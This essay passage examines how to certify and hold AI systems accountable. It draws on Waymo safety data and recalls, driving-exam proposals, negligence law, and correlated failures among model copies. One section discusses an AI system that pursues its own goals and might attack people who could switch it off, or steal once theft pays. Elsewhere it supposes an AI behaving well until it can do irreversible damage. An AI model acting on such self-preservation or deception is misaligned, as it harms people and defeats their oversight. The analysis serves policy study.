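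In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed a person in another car. The taxi didn't cause the crash, but Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. With one death, a fleet would need about 465 million miles to show that its death rate was below 1.02 per 100 million miles, and with two it would need about 617 million.

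These figures are only a rough guide, partly because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. The two rates also measure different things. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, traffic as a whole has one crash per 200 miles, but each car has one per 100 miles. Comparing all deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars, per Waymo mile, with national deaths per mile would therefore make Waymo look more dangerous than it is. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes that avoid this problem, and plans to use them once it has driven enough miles.

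That may not take very long. If Waymo's cars are really involved in 80 percent fewer deaths than average, driving about 617 million miles would give a better than 80 percent chance of showing that they are safer. Waymo says its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so it could reach that distance by early 2028 even if the fleet doesn't grow. Kalra and Paddock considered such distances impractical, but they assumed a fleet of 100 cars. Their calculation still holds for a fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers.

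Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid the mistakes people make, but it can't show whether they make new ones, since every crash in the sample began with a human error.

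### What a software update does to the count

All these totals combine miles driven by many versions of the software. Waymo defends this by noting that researchers commonly group different manufacturers' automatic brakes to estimate how well they work, and that smaller groups would give less certain results. Both points are fair, but a passenger's car runs one version, and a new version can have faults that the old one never showed.

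Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a release dated August 20, 2025, that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. In some encounters after the update, the software classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The rule against blocking priority vehicles had been in earlier versions, but it caused this behavior only after the update. NHTSA notes that Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so most of its record at that time came from before the fault appeared.

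The faulty release ran across the fleet from mid-September until Waymo began replacing it on November 5, covering roughly 14 million miles at about 2 million miles a week. Even with no deaths in that distance, the rule of three would only show that the release's death rate was below about 21 per 100 million miles, or 20 times the human rate. Less severe crashes are easier to check. Over 14 million miles, Waymo's usual rate would produce about 9 injury crashes, compared with 53 for human drivers, so a regulator could tell within weeks if a new release was much worse.

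A count of crashes would not have revealed the school-bus fault, because it caused none. Waymo found it through its own monitoring and police citations. When announcing the recall, the company said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Cars with an excellent average record can still be dangerous around school buses, since such encounters make up a tiny part of the miles they drive.

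Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and had updated all of them by November 17, 2025. By late January the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, including some after the update, Education Week (2026) reported. In one of the later cases, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus on January 12 and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Miles counted as driverless therefore also depend on people whom no road test of the software would examine.

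In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If there were no citations, later updates may have solved the problem, or the cars may have met fewer buses in difficult situations. We can't tell which without knowing how many such encounters the cars had.

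The same month, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several of the company's cars entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that the company had issued two recalls, one over how its cars respond to closed freeway lanes, for which it has not yet finished a fix, and another over how they respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. Its published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it would not have helped a regulator judge this risk.

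The previous version's record still has some value after an update. In the conservative Bayesian method, it could justify a higher starting confidence in the new version, especially if the update is small. The school-bus release suggests that assessors should be careful about judging an update to be small, since a change to how the car predicted other vehicles altered how it obeyed a traffic law.

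### A driving examination for machines

An exam could check each new version before it carried passengers. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (2026) that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. Henry Liu told Fortune that companies would meet less resistance from cities if their vehicles had passed a test, and that any company ready to deploy on a large scale should find the basic test he proposes easy.

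Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued in 2015 that sensors, maps and software would differ between manufacturers, so cars would vary in ability much as people do. Degroat (2015), in *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, describes their licensing proposal and notes that most human driving tests measure vision, knowledge of the rules, and physical skill at driving. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) proposed a longer program in which vehicles pass simulations, road tests and outside review at successive stages.

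Anyone who defends the exam on the grounds of public trust has to show that the trust would be deserved. People tend to assume that a machine with one human ability has the others that usually go with it, and a familiar license could encourage this mistake. Sifakis objects to driving tests for machines partly for this reason. An easy test might mislead a city into dropping its opposition to a car that passed.

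Failing a short road test is strong evidence against a self-driving car, but passing one does little to show that the car is safe. A car that makes a serious error every 5 miles on average will fail a 20-mile test 98 percent of the time. But a car that makes one every 1,000 miles will pass 98 percent of the time, even though it would be far more dangerous than an ordinary driver. Americans report about one crash for every 530,000 miles they drive.

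Examiners can do much better by filling the test with hazards. In *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test* (2018), Saripalli, an engineer who develops autonomous shuttles, proposed that regulators run human drivers and driving software through the same scenarios many times and certify software that does at least as well as the humans. They would test updates the same way. He compares this with drug approval, in which regulators judge whether a medicine works without needing to know how. He thinks the tests should be stricter than human ones because a machine has no instinct or self-preservation. His scenarios include construction zones and police officers whose directions contradict the traffic lights. Both resemble situations that led to Waymo recalls eight years later.

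An exam like this would probably have been useful in 2025. If a new release passed 100 varied encounters with school buses, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3 percent on its failure rate in similar encounters. Passing 3,000 encounters in a good simulator would lower the bound to 0.1 percent. However, it is hard to know what to vary. The Waymo cars drove on when their software classified them as being in another vehicle's way, so a test with a parked bus on an empty road might have missed the fault.

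Any list of scenarios has this problem. London and Danks point out in *Regulating Autonomous Systems* that engineers build autonomous systems precisely for situations that nobody can specify beforehand. In April 2026, for example, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road but then drove into it, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026). Its software had detected that the water might be too deep. Examiners can add floods to the list after such an incident, and a developer can train for whatever is on the list.

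New human drivers improve with practice, so many places license them in stages, starting with easier conditions. Fortune (2015) reported another objection, that staged licensing suits machines poorly because driving in good weather doesn't make the software better in bad weather. Only an update does that, and the updated software is partly different from the version that passed the test. Machine learning weakens this objection somewhat, since a developer can use data from easy trips to train the next version. Staged licensing also limits the harm from undiscovered faults, even if the car learns nothing.

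### Rules that combine tests, safety cases and monitoring

Because each kind of evidence has different gaps, regulators increasingly ask for more than one kind. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer can include proofs, simulations and road tests, and has to explain why they are sufficient together. Waymo prepares a safety case and checks every new release against its own criteria. The faulty release of August 2025 passed those checks, which is a reason for adding outside review and continued monitoring.

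Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to have government approval. A vehicle must meet what the act calls the self-driving test, which means it must be able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Despite its name, the test is a legal condition, and the government can decide what evidence will satisfy it. The act requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take responsibility for how each approved vehicle drives, and regulators can monitor the vehicle, demand changes and withdraw approval. Parliament left much of the detail to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

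The British standard is higher than the human average that Waymo uses. It comes from the law on careless driving, which judges a driver against someone careful and competent, however badly other people drive. When the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin on January 12, five other vehicles also passed the bus. Comparing the car with average drivers might therefore excuse it, but a careful and competent driver would have waited. However, "careful and competent" is much less exact than a death rate, and someone has to decide what such a driver would do in each situation.

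United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States apply to new vehicles, show how far regulators can make this exact. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways. Suppose a slower car moves into the lane ahead, at a closing speed of v meters per second. If its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is greater than

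v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term allows for braking at 6 meters per second squared, and the second for the delay before the brakes take effect. At a closing speed of 10 meters per second, the car must avoid any collision that is more than about 1.2 seconds away. This is a formal specification of good driving, but only for one maneuver on one type of road.

For automated driving in general, the UN has moved away from writing such a formula for every hazard. In January 2026 a working party approved a draft regulation and sent it to its parent forum for a vote that June. Under the draft, a manufacturer must submit a safety case and let authorities audit how it manages safety. The authorities also test the vehicle on tracks and real roads. Once its vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report serious incidents. Audits can catch careless engineering, and tests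 can catch gross incompetence. Monitoring can catch some of what both miss, but only after the cars are carrying passengers.

Monitoring works only if companies report honestly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but ran her over, failed to detect her beneath it, and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. Bauranov (2026) writes in *Crash Course for Robotaxis* that Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report. Cruise lost its operating permit, and General Motors eventually shut it down. The British act makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify important safety information about its vehicles.

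## Judging and punishing professionals after the fact

Britain's law on self-driving cars requires regulators to decide in advance how safely a careful and competent person would drive. Courts usually face that kind of question after an injury. They don't need a complete definition of good driving or good surgery, because they only have to decide whether one person met the standard of care on one occasion. The standard of care is the level of conduct the law demands, and for professionals it generally depends on what a competent peer would have done.

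A patient who sues a surgeon for negligence must show that the surgeon fell below the profession's standard of care and that the lapse caused the injury. This test works well when one surgeon does something other surgeons would never do, but it is harder to apply when the whole profession takes the same risk. That could easily happen in AI, where a few companies build the leading models.

### Five cases about common practice

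In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. In a gale off New Jersey, each tug lost the last of its three barges. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter partly because of those forecasts. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* kept going. Their captains' own radios weren't working, and the company that owned the tugs hadn't supplied any.

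Only one company on the coast equipped its tugs with radios, according to the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). But Judge Learned Hand refused to accept common practice as a complete defense, because a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote of "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". This went further than the case required, since some tugs did have radios and Hand had no universal practice to overrule.

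In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand put his reasoning as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. With invented figures, a $100 radio that removed a 1 percent chance of losing a $50,000 barge would be worth buying, because it would prevent an expected loss of $500.

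English courts gave doctors more protection. In 1954 John Bolam, a patient at a London psychiatric hospital, had electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a seizure. The doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and didn't restrain him, and the seizure dislocated both his hips and broke his pelvis. According to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* (2021), one psychiatrist testified that it was foolhardy not to hold a patient down, while other witnesses thought relaxant drugs could be fatal.

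The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital in 1957. MDDUS points out that if this test were applied strictly, nobody could prove negligence when bad practice was the norm.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State did what Hand had only described and found eye doctors negligent even though they had followed their profession's standard. Barbara Helling first saw the doctors in 1959, but they didn't measure the pressure in her eyes until October 1968, when she was 32 and glaucoma had already destroyed most of her field of vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession didn't require routine pressure tests before age 40, because only about one person in 25,000 has the disease by then. The judges quoted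 Hand and ruled that the doctors should have tested her anyway, because the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive.

The judges didn't work out what testing everyone would cost. Finding one case would take about 25,000 tests. If the loss of a patient's sight is valued at $1 million and the test always prevents it, Hand's formula justifies spending up to $40 per patient, including the cost of following up false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged 1 percent of healthy patients, doctors would investigate about 250 of them for each real case. The ruling may still have been right, but eye specialists were better placed to weigh these costs than judges deciding one blind patient's case.

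Justice Utter agreed with the result but worried that the court was blaming doctors who had taken every precaution their colleagues would have. He thought the ruling came close to strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm even when not at fault.

The next important English case concerned Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old in the hospital with breathing difficulties in 1984. Nurses called a senior doctor to two alarming episodes, but neither she nor a deputy came. After a third episode his heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage and later died. The health authority admitted a doctor should have come, but the doctor said she wouldn't have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come. His mother could win only by showing that leaving the tube out would also have been negligent. Five experts said any competent doctor would have inserted it, and three disagreed, according to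 *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998).

In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against her. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said a court could reject expert opinion that had no logical support, but would very seldom be right to do so. He found the three experts' view logical because inserting the tube meant anesthetizing a small child. *The Bolam Test Lives On* objects that judges routinely choose between experts in other kinds of cases. In *Case analysis*, Jones (2002), a barrister with experience in pediatric intensive care, thought the court should have asked whether the hospital had a safe system for a child whose airway might close.

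Nadine Montgomery's case concerned what doctors tell patients. She was diabetic and gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Her doctor hadn't told her about a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through her pelvis. The doctor thought grave harm to the baby was very unlikely, and that women who knew of the risk would choose a cesarean. Complications during the delivery left the baby with serious disabilities.

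Lower courts applied the Bolam test and ruled against Nadine Montgomery. In the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), all seven judges ruled for her. They held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. The judges saw no reason to defer to medical custom on disclosure, because how much doctors choose to tell patients doesn't depend on medical learning.

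The distinction would also be useful in cases about AI. Engineers know more than judges about how to test a model, but they can't determine from that knowledge how much risk other people should accept, or whether to warn users about a known fault.

### The 2024 American restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law called restatements. Its members approved one on medical malpractice in 2024. The restatement defines reasonable care by what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers". Common practice is evidence of this standard but no longer the standard itself. Nikolic (2026) explains in *Regarded as Competent* that a doctor can no longer rely on a common practice that most doctors regard as deficient.

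Courts don't have to follow the restatement. New York's highest court still uses customary practice as the main test. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) warn doctors that many courts will continue to rely on customary practice for now.

Professionals still mostly control the standard of care under the new wording. In an example that resembles *Helling*, a patient with no expert witness relies on a common-sense comparison of costs and benefits, and loses. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2025) quotes a related American Law Institute comment that if professionals of any kind agree on how to meet the standard of care, "the jury may not second-guess that determination". In other kinds of business, the jury may second-guess it, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

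The drafters treat professionals differently because jurors would struggle to evaluate professional methods from scratch. Nikolic accepts this reason but thinks it justifies deference only as far as professional opinion reflects the evidence. In another of the restatement's examples, an expert testifies that a surgeon's old tourniquet technique damages nerves. The surgeon is not liable, because a respectable minority of competent physicians still uses the technique. Nikolic would have the jury consider whether the evidence of harm had become so strong that this minority's acceptance of the technique should no longer be a defense. Expert witnesses would still have to explain that evidence, so the jury wouldn't be left to guess at the risks and benefits.

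The restatement also lets a doctor use compliance with an authoritative guideline as sufficient evidence of proper care, but a patient can't prove negligence just by showing a departure from one. Hall defends this difference by arguing that several approaches may be reasonable and that guidelines often set ideals, not minimums. He also cites a case in which a court gave guidelines no weight because they were written to protect members in litigation. Safety guidelines written by AI companies could deserve the same suspicion.

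In 2016 Frakes and Jena compared American states that had changed how they defined negligence by doctors. Care seemed to improve where the new definition demanded more of doctors, and they found no sign that care got worse where it demanded less. Caps on damages had no clear effect on quality. This supports letting courts ask for more than local custom, at least when they borrow the higher standard from other doctors. It gives less support to a court that invents its own standard, as in *Helling*.

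### A safety test that nobody runs

In a hypothetical case, several companies sell AI systems that recommend drug doses to hospitals. All the companies are competent by industry standards, and none tests whether its system detects a mention of kidney disease deep in a long patient record. The test would cost $100,000. One system misses such a mention and recommends a dose that kills the patient.

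| Rule | Question for the court | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Bolam | Do responsible developers accept leaving out the test? | The developer wins |
| Bolitho | Can their reasons withstand logical analysis? | The developer wins unless its reasons make no sense |
| *The T.J. Hooper* | Would a prudent developer have run the test? | The family probably wins |
| 2024 restatement | Do similar developers believe that leaving it out is competent? | It depends on what they believe |

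The restatement row assumes that a court would treat developers as professionals. If the court did, the family might win by finding messages in which engineers at several companies admitted they should run the test but had no time. The rule would also give companies a reason to discourage such messages. Andreas Lubitz had a similar reason to hide his depression from the doctors who examined him for his pilot's license.

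Even under *The T.J. Hooper*, whether skipping a test was negligent depends on the test's cost and the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose the test costs $100,000 and a death counts as a $10 million loss. If the test would remove a 2 percent chance of one death, it would prevent an expected loss of $200,000, twice its cost. If it would remove only a 0.5 percent chance, the expected loss would be $50,000, and a prudent developer could skip it. It is possible that nobody knew the probability before the patient died.

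The family must also prove causation, which Patrick Bolitho's mother failed to do. They have to show that the test would probably have prevented the death, and a test that finds such faults only 40 percent of the time probably wouldn't have. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI investigator using ordinary conversation alone failed in most of its audits. A developer that skipped such an audit could truthfully argue that it would probably have missed the problem. The worse the available tests are, the easier it is to escape liability for skipping them. Some American courts soften the causation rule in medical cases by awarding partial damages for a lost chance.

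### Who counts as a peer of an AI system

The choice between *Bolam* and *The T.J. Hooper* depends largely on whether courts treat AI developers as a profession. In "AI Malpractice" (2024), the legal scholar Bryan Choi argues that courts defer to custom when a service is essential, mistakes can be severe and experts can't agree on one right way to do the work. He thinks AI isn't yet essential enough to qualify, so he favors strict liability for now. Later, courts could apply the malpractice standard to the parts of AI work that need judgment, and ordinary reasonable care to the parts where experts agree.

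Under strict liability, the family in the example would win whether or not other developers ran the test. Choi's reason for postponing deference weakens as people come to depend on AI. But courts also defer to doctors because doctors know things that jurors don't. When engineers can't predict how their own models will behave, a court has less expertise to defer to.

A court could also judge the AI system's own action by comparing it with what a competent doctor or driver would have done. Patients would then have the same protection whether a doctor or an AI system treated them. But a machine might make fewer mistakes than people overall and still make some that no competent person would make. A surgeon can't escape liability for one careless operation by pointing to a good record. By the same reasoning, Waymo's low crash rate is no defense when one of its cars drives past a loading school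 bus.

Comparing an AI system with other AI models would excuse any mistake that most of them make, and they could share many mistakes because developers train them on similar data. Comparing developers with one another makes more sense when the complaint is about a choice that people made, such as skipping a test. Even then, a handful of competing companies is a poor substitute for a responsible body of medical opinion, because each company has a commercial reason to approve of the others' shortcuts.

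Ryan Abbott, another legal scholar, proposed a reasonableness standard for machines in 2018. It would apply when a machine takes over a person's job and the supplier can show that the machine is safer than a reasonable person. Courts would then judge the machine's act as if a person had done it, and the supplier would pay only if the act would have been negligent. Suppliers may otherwise face strict liability for defective products, so this standard would reward them for replacing people with safer machines. Once such machines became common, Abbott would have courts judge people by what a reasonable machine would have done.

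Abbott's rule would spare courts from investigating how a neural network reached its decision, but it is hard to show that the machine is safer. Even Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough to show that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. It is also unclear how a reasonable person would perform a task that no person could do, such as checking a million patient records overnight.

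### Recent cases and laws on AI

Courts have mostly avoided these questions by applying existing law to the companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, killed himself. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what care the company owed him. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver assistance system. It held Tesla liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

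Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for the incorrect advice it gave about fares.

Character Technologies also faces a complaint that raises questions about enforcement by professional licensing boards. Cooley (2026), a law firm, reports that a Pennsylvania investigator opened an account on the company's platform, searched for "psychiatry" and talked with a character. A complaint is only an allegation, but a ruling could help show when a company becomes responsible for a chatbot that acts like a doctor.

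Developers can also try to limit their liability through their terms of use. OpenAI reworded its policies on legal and medical advice in October 2025, but ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). Hospitals have had little success with this approach. In 1963 California's highest court held that a hospital couldn't make patients give up the right to sue for negligence as a condition of admission. An AI company that wants to be trusted as professionals are would struggle to explain why it should be able to disclaim liability for negligence.

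### What sanctions achieve

Sanctions against professionals serve several purposes. The threat of punishment may deter carelessness. Suspending a license stops a dangerous practitioner from practicing, damages compensate the victim, and an investigation can teach others how to avoid the same mistake. Sanctioning an AI system can't serve all of these purposes in the way sanctioning a person does.

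The threat of punishment deters even doctors less reliably than one might expect. Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020 and found that most showed no link between the risk of a malpractice suit and the quality of care. One reason may be that doctors carry insurance. Another is that few injured patients sue. Researchers who examined New York hospital records from 1984 identified 280 patients injured by negligence, only 8 of whom had filed a claim. Fear of losing a license might still deter doctors, because insurance wouldn't restore their right to practice.

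A penalty deters an AI system only if the system cares about it and changes its behavior to avoid it. Current models have no money to lose, and nobody has shown that they care about being withdrawn the way a pilot cares about being grounded. The penalty therefore has to fall on the developer, which can run more tests, delay a release or retrain the model. Employers are already in a similar position, since the law often makes them pay for their employees' negligence. But an employer also relies on the employee's own fear of punishment, and a developer can't count on a model having that fear.

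Companies don't always respond to penalties either. The fines against Air France and Airbus over flight 447 were too small to deter an airline or a manufacturer by themselves, though damage to a company's reputation may matter more. The engineers who made a risky decision may have left by the time a court rules on it, and the company's shareholders then pay the penalty.

Removal from practice could work better for AI than for people. In 2016 Studdert and colleagues reported that about 1 percent of American doctors accounted for 32 percent of paid malpractice claims over ten years, which suggests that licensing boards leave some dangerous doctors in practice. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it everywhere within hours. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights, because other people can keep running their copies. A hospital that has reorganized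 its work around a model may also resist losing it.

Compensation doesn't depend on a machine's motives. A large AI company can pay a bereaved family more easily than a surgeon can, and insurance can cover a small company.

Judging failures after the fact may help AI most by providing lessons for preventing new ones. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on closed claims. It found that breathing problems caused the largest group of injuries, which strengthened the case for better monitoring of patients' oxygen and breathing. An AI developer that learned of a fatal error could look for the same fault in every version of its model and add the case to its tests. But courts are an unreliable source of such lessons. The legal scholar Stephen Gilles points out that American juries in negligence cases usually give a verdict without explaining it. Settlements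 can also keep the facts private.

### AI agents with something to lose

Some scholars think AI systems could eventually respond to law directly. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about whether future robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. People already live peacefully alongside strangers whose values they don't know, because both sides benefit from keeping the law. If robots used the same laws to protect their property from one another, robbing humans would threaten a system the robots needed.

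In 2024, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein developed a related proposal for AI systems that pursue their own goals. They argue that an AI system that people can switch off or retrain at any time has little to lose by attacking them, and that people who know this have a reason to strike first. They would give such systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then gain from repeated trade, and fighting would end those gains.

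A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an AI system earns v a year from trade and the chance of trade continuing from one year to the next is d. Its expected earnings, including this year's, are

v / (1 − d).

If v is $10 million and d is 0.95, the gains from future trade come to $200 million. An agent that cared only about money would have no reason to steal less than $200 million if the theft ended all future trade. The law could also punish the agent by taking its property.

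By the same formula, the proposal fails if an agent could steal $1 billion and keep it, because the agent would do better to steal. The incentive to trade peacefully lasts only while people can enforce the law or offer something worth more than the agent could take. Hanson's argument has a similar weakness, because a legal system can protect its members while excluding everyone else. Colonial powers enforced contracts among their own citizens while taking other people's land. AI systems could likewise keep peace among themselves while stealing from humans.

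The proposal also requires an AI system to have fairly stable goals and a lasting identity. It isn't obvious whom a court would fine if one copy of a model broke a contract, or whether the fine would still deter the model after retraining. Letting AI systems own property would also give a badly motivated system more resources. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a more limited approach in 2025, in which the law would impose duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights, and developers would design the agents to obey the law. That would avoid some of these dangers, but developers would have to know that the agents obeyed, which is the problem certification is supposed to solve.

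Utah passed a law in 2024 that prevents its government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. For now, anyone who uses professional accountability as a model for AI has to rely on the accountability of the companies that make or use it.

### Harms that courts cannot put right

A court can judge a professional after the fact only if someone notices the harm, the defendant can pay for it, and enough people and institutions survive to hold a trial. Most medical errors meet the last two conditions, but some possible harms from AI might not.

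Some harms are visible only in statistics. Suppose that 2 percent of patients with a certain illness normally have a stroke, or about 200 in 10,000, and that an AI system's advice raises the number to 300. The advice has caused 100 strokes, but each of the 300 patients can show only a one-in-three chance that it caused theirs. Courts normally require more than an even chance, so all 300 could lose their cases. A regulator with access to the data could act on the total without identifying the 100 victims.

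Other harms are too large for the defendant to pay for. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analyzed what he called the judgment-proof problem. Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the resulting probability of an accident, h the harm and y the company's assets. Society's expected cost is

x + p(x)h,

but under strict liability the company's own expected cost is only

x + p(x) min(h, y),

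because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a $15 million safety test would lower the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The test would prevent $50 million in expected harm. But a company with $2 billion in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so the test lowers its expected payment by only $10 million, and the company saves money by skipping it.

A negligence rule can do better here, as Shavell showed. If the standard of care requires only that a company run the test, a company that runs it owes nothing after an accident. Running the test then removes a 1 percent chance of losing $2 billion, which is worth $20 million to the company and is more than the test costs. This is an argument against relying on Choi's strict liability for developers with few assets. But a negligence rule has this advantage only if courts would find it negligent to skip the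 test. Under the Bolam rule, a company whose competitors all skipped the test would owe nothing for skipping it too, so it would have no financial reason to run it.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil replied to the judgment-proof problem in 2024. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous AI, require them to carry insurance, and add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a disaster could have happened. Suppose a fault had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster too large to pay for, with a cost of $10 trillion, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that a court could handle. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, a court would have to add

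$100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion

to the damages for the smaller accident.

This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters that nobody could sue over afterwards. However, courts would have to estimate tiny probabilities with little or no data, and experts could disagree about them by a factor of a thousand. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the smaller accident killed one person and ordinary damages were $10 million, Weil's figure would be a thousand times that amount. Legislatures might have to change the law, and even then constitutional limits could remain.

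The proposal also depends on a smaller, punishable accident happening before an irreversible one. There would be no such warning if an AI system behaved well until it could do irreversible damage. Compulsory insurance could help before any accident, because an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect the developer's work. But insurers have limited assets and may not want the business. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies.

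Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large American plant now carries about $500 million in private insurance, and the industry shares further losses up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The act caps liability at that total, so the threat of damages gives plant owners no extra reason to prevent the worst accidents. The public relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to guard against those accidents by examining operators and inspecting plants beforehand.

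## One certified model in many copies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines reactor operators one at a time, so if it passes someone unfit, one plant gets one bad operator. A certificate for an AI model would cover every copy of it, and a developer can run thousands or millions of copies at once. Any flaw the examiners missed would be in all of them.

Suppose 10,000 pilots have passed an examination, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a hidden defect. On average, one is defective. Now suppose a single AI model with the same chance of a hidden defect flies 10,000 planes. The average number of defective pilots is still one, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000.

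The model is more likely than the people to leave the airlines with no defective pilots (99.99 percent against 37 percent). But its worst case is far worse. Every copy of the model being defective (a 1 in 10,000 chance) is slightly more likely than seven or more of the people being defective (about 1 in 12,000).

If harm is proportional to the number of defective pilots, the two fleets are equally dangerous on average. But harm can grow faster, since an airline can easily replace one pilot but not all of them. If harm grows with the square of the number, the expected harm from the model is about 5,000 times as high. A single human professional also has limited reach, since even Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients, could kill only those he saw himself.

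Real pilots aren't fully independent, because they learn from similar manuals and instructors. None of the 13 crews that the BEA compared with flight 447 seems to have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Copies of a model that share a flaw don't necessarily fail at the same moment. A model that overlooks a drug interaction will make the mistake in different hospitals on different days. But some events affect every copy at once, such as a faulty update or a newly published prompt that defeats the model's safeguards. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows that under standard measures of financial risk, adding more copies doesn't dilute this kind of shock.

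### Why a second copy is a poor check

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault makes many supposedly separate units fail together. It weakens any safeguard that relies on a second opinion. Suppose two reviewers each get a case wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers are each wrong in 1 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 case in 10,000. If the correlation between their errors is 0.7, both are wrong in about 70 cases in 10,000, so the second reviewer misses about 70 percent of the first one's errors.

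Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The copies differed at all because language models choose their words partly at random. A standard formula converts the correlation among N forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

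Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies to hardly more. A simulated betting market of ten copies got 67.6 percent of questions right, no better than one copy alone, which got 70.2 percent. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the copies seem more alike than they would on other topics. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an even higher correlation, about 0.91, when small models estimated quantities twice.

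Begin and colleagues also found that training on people's preferences between answers, which developers use to make models helpful and safe, raised the correlation, from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-parameter model. If this holds for larger models, the training that helps a model pass its examination could also make its copies worse at checking one another.

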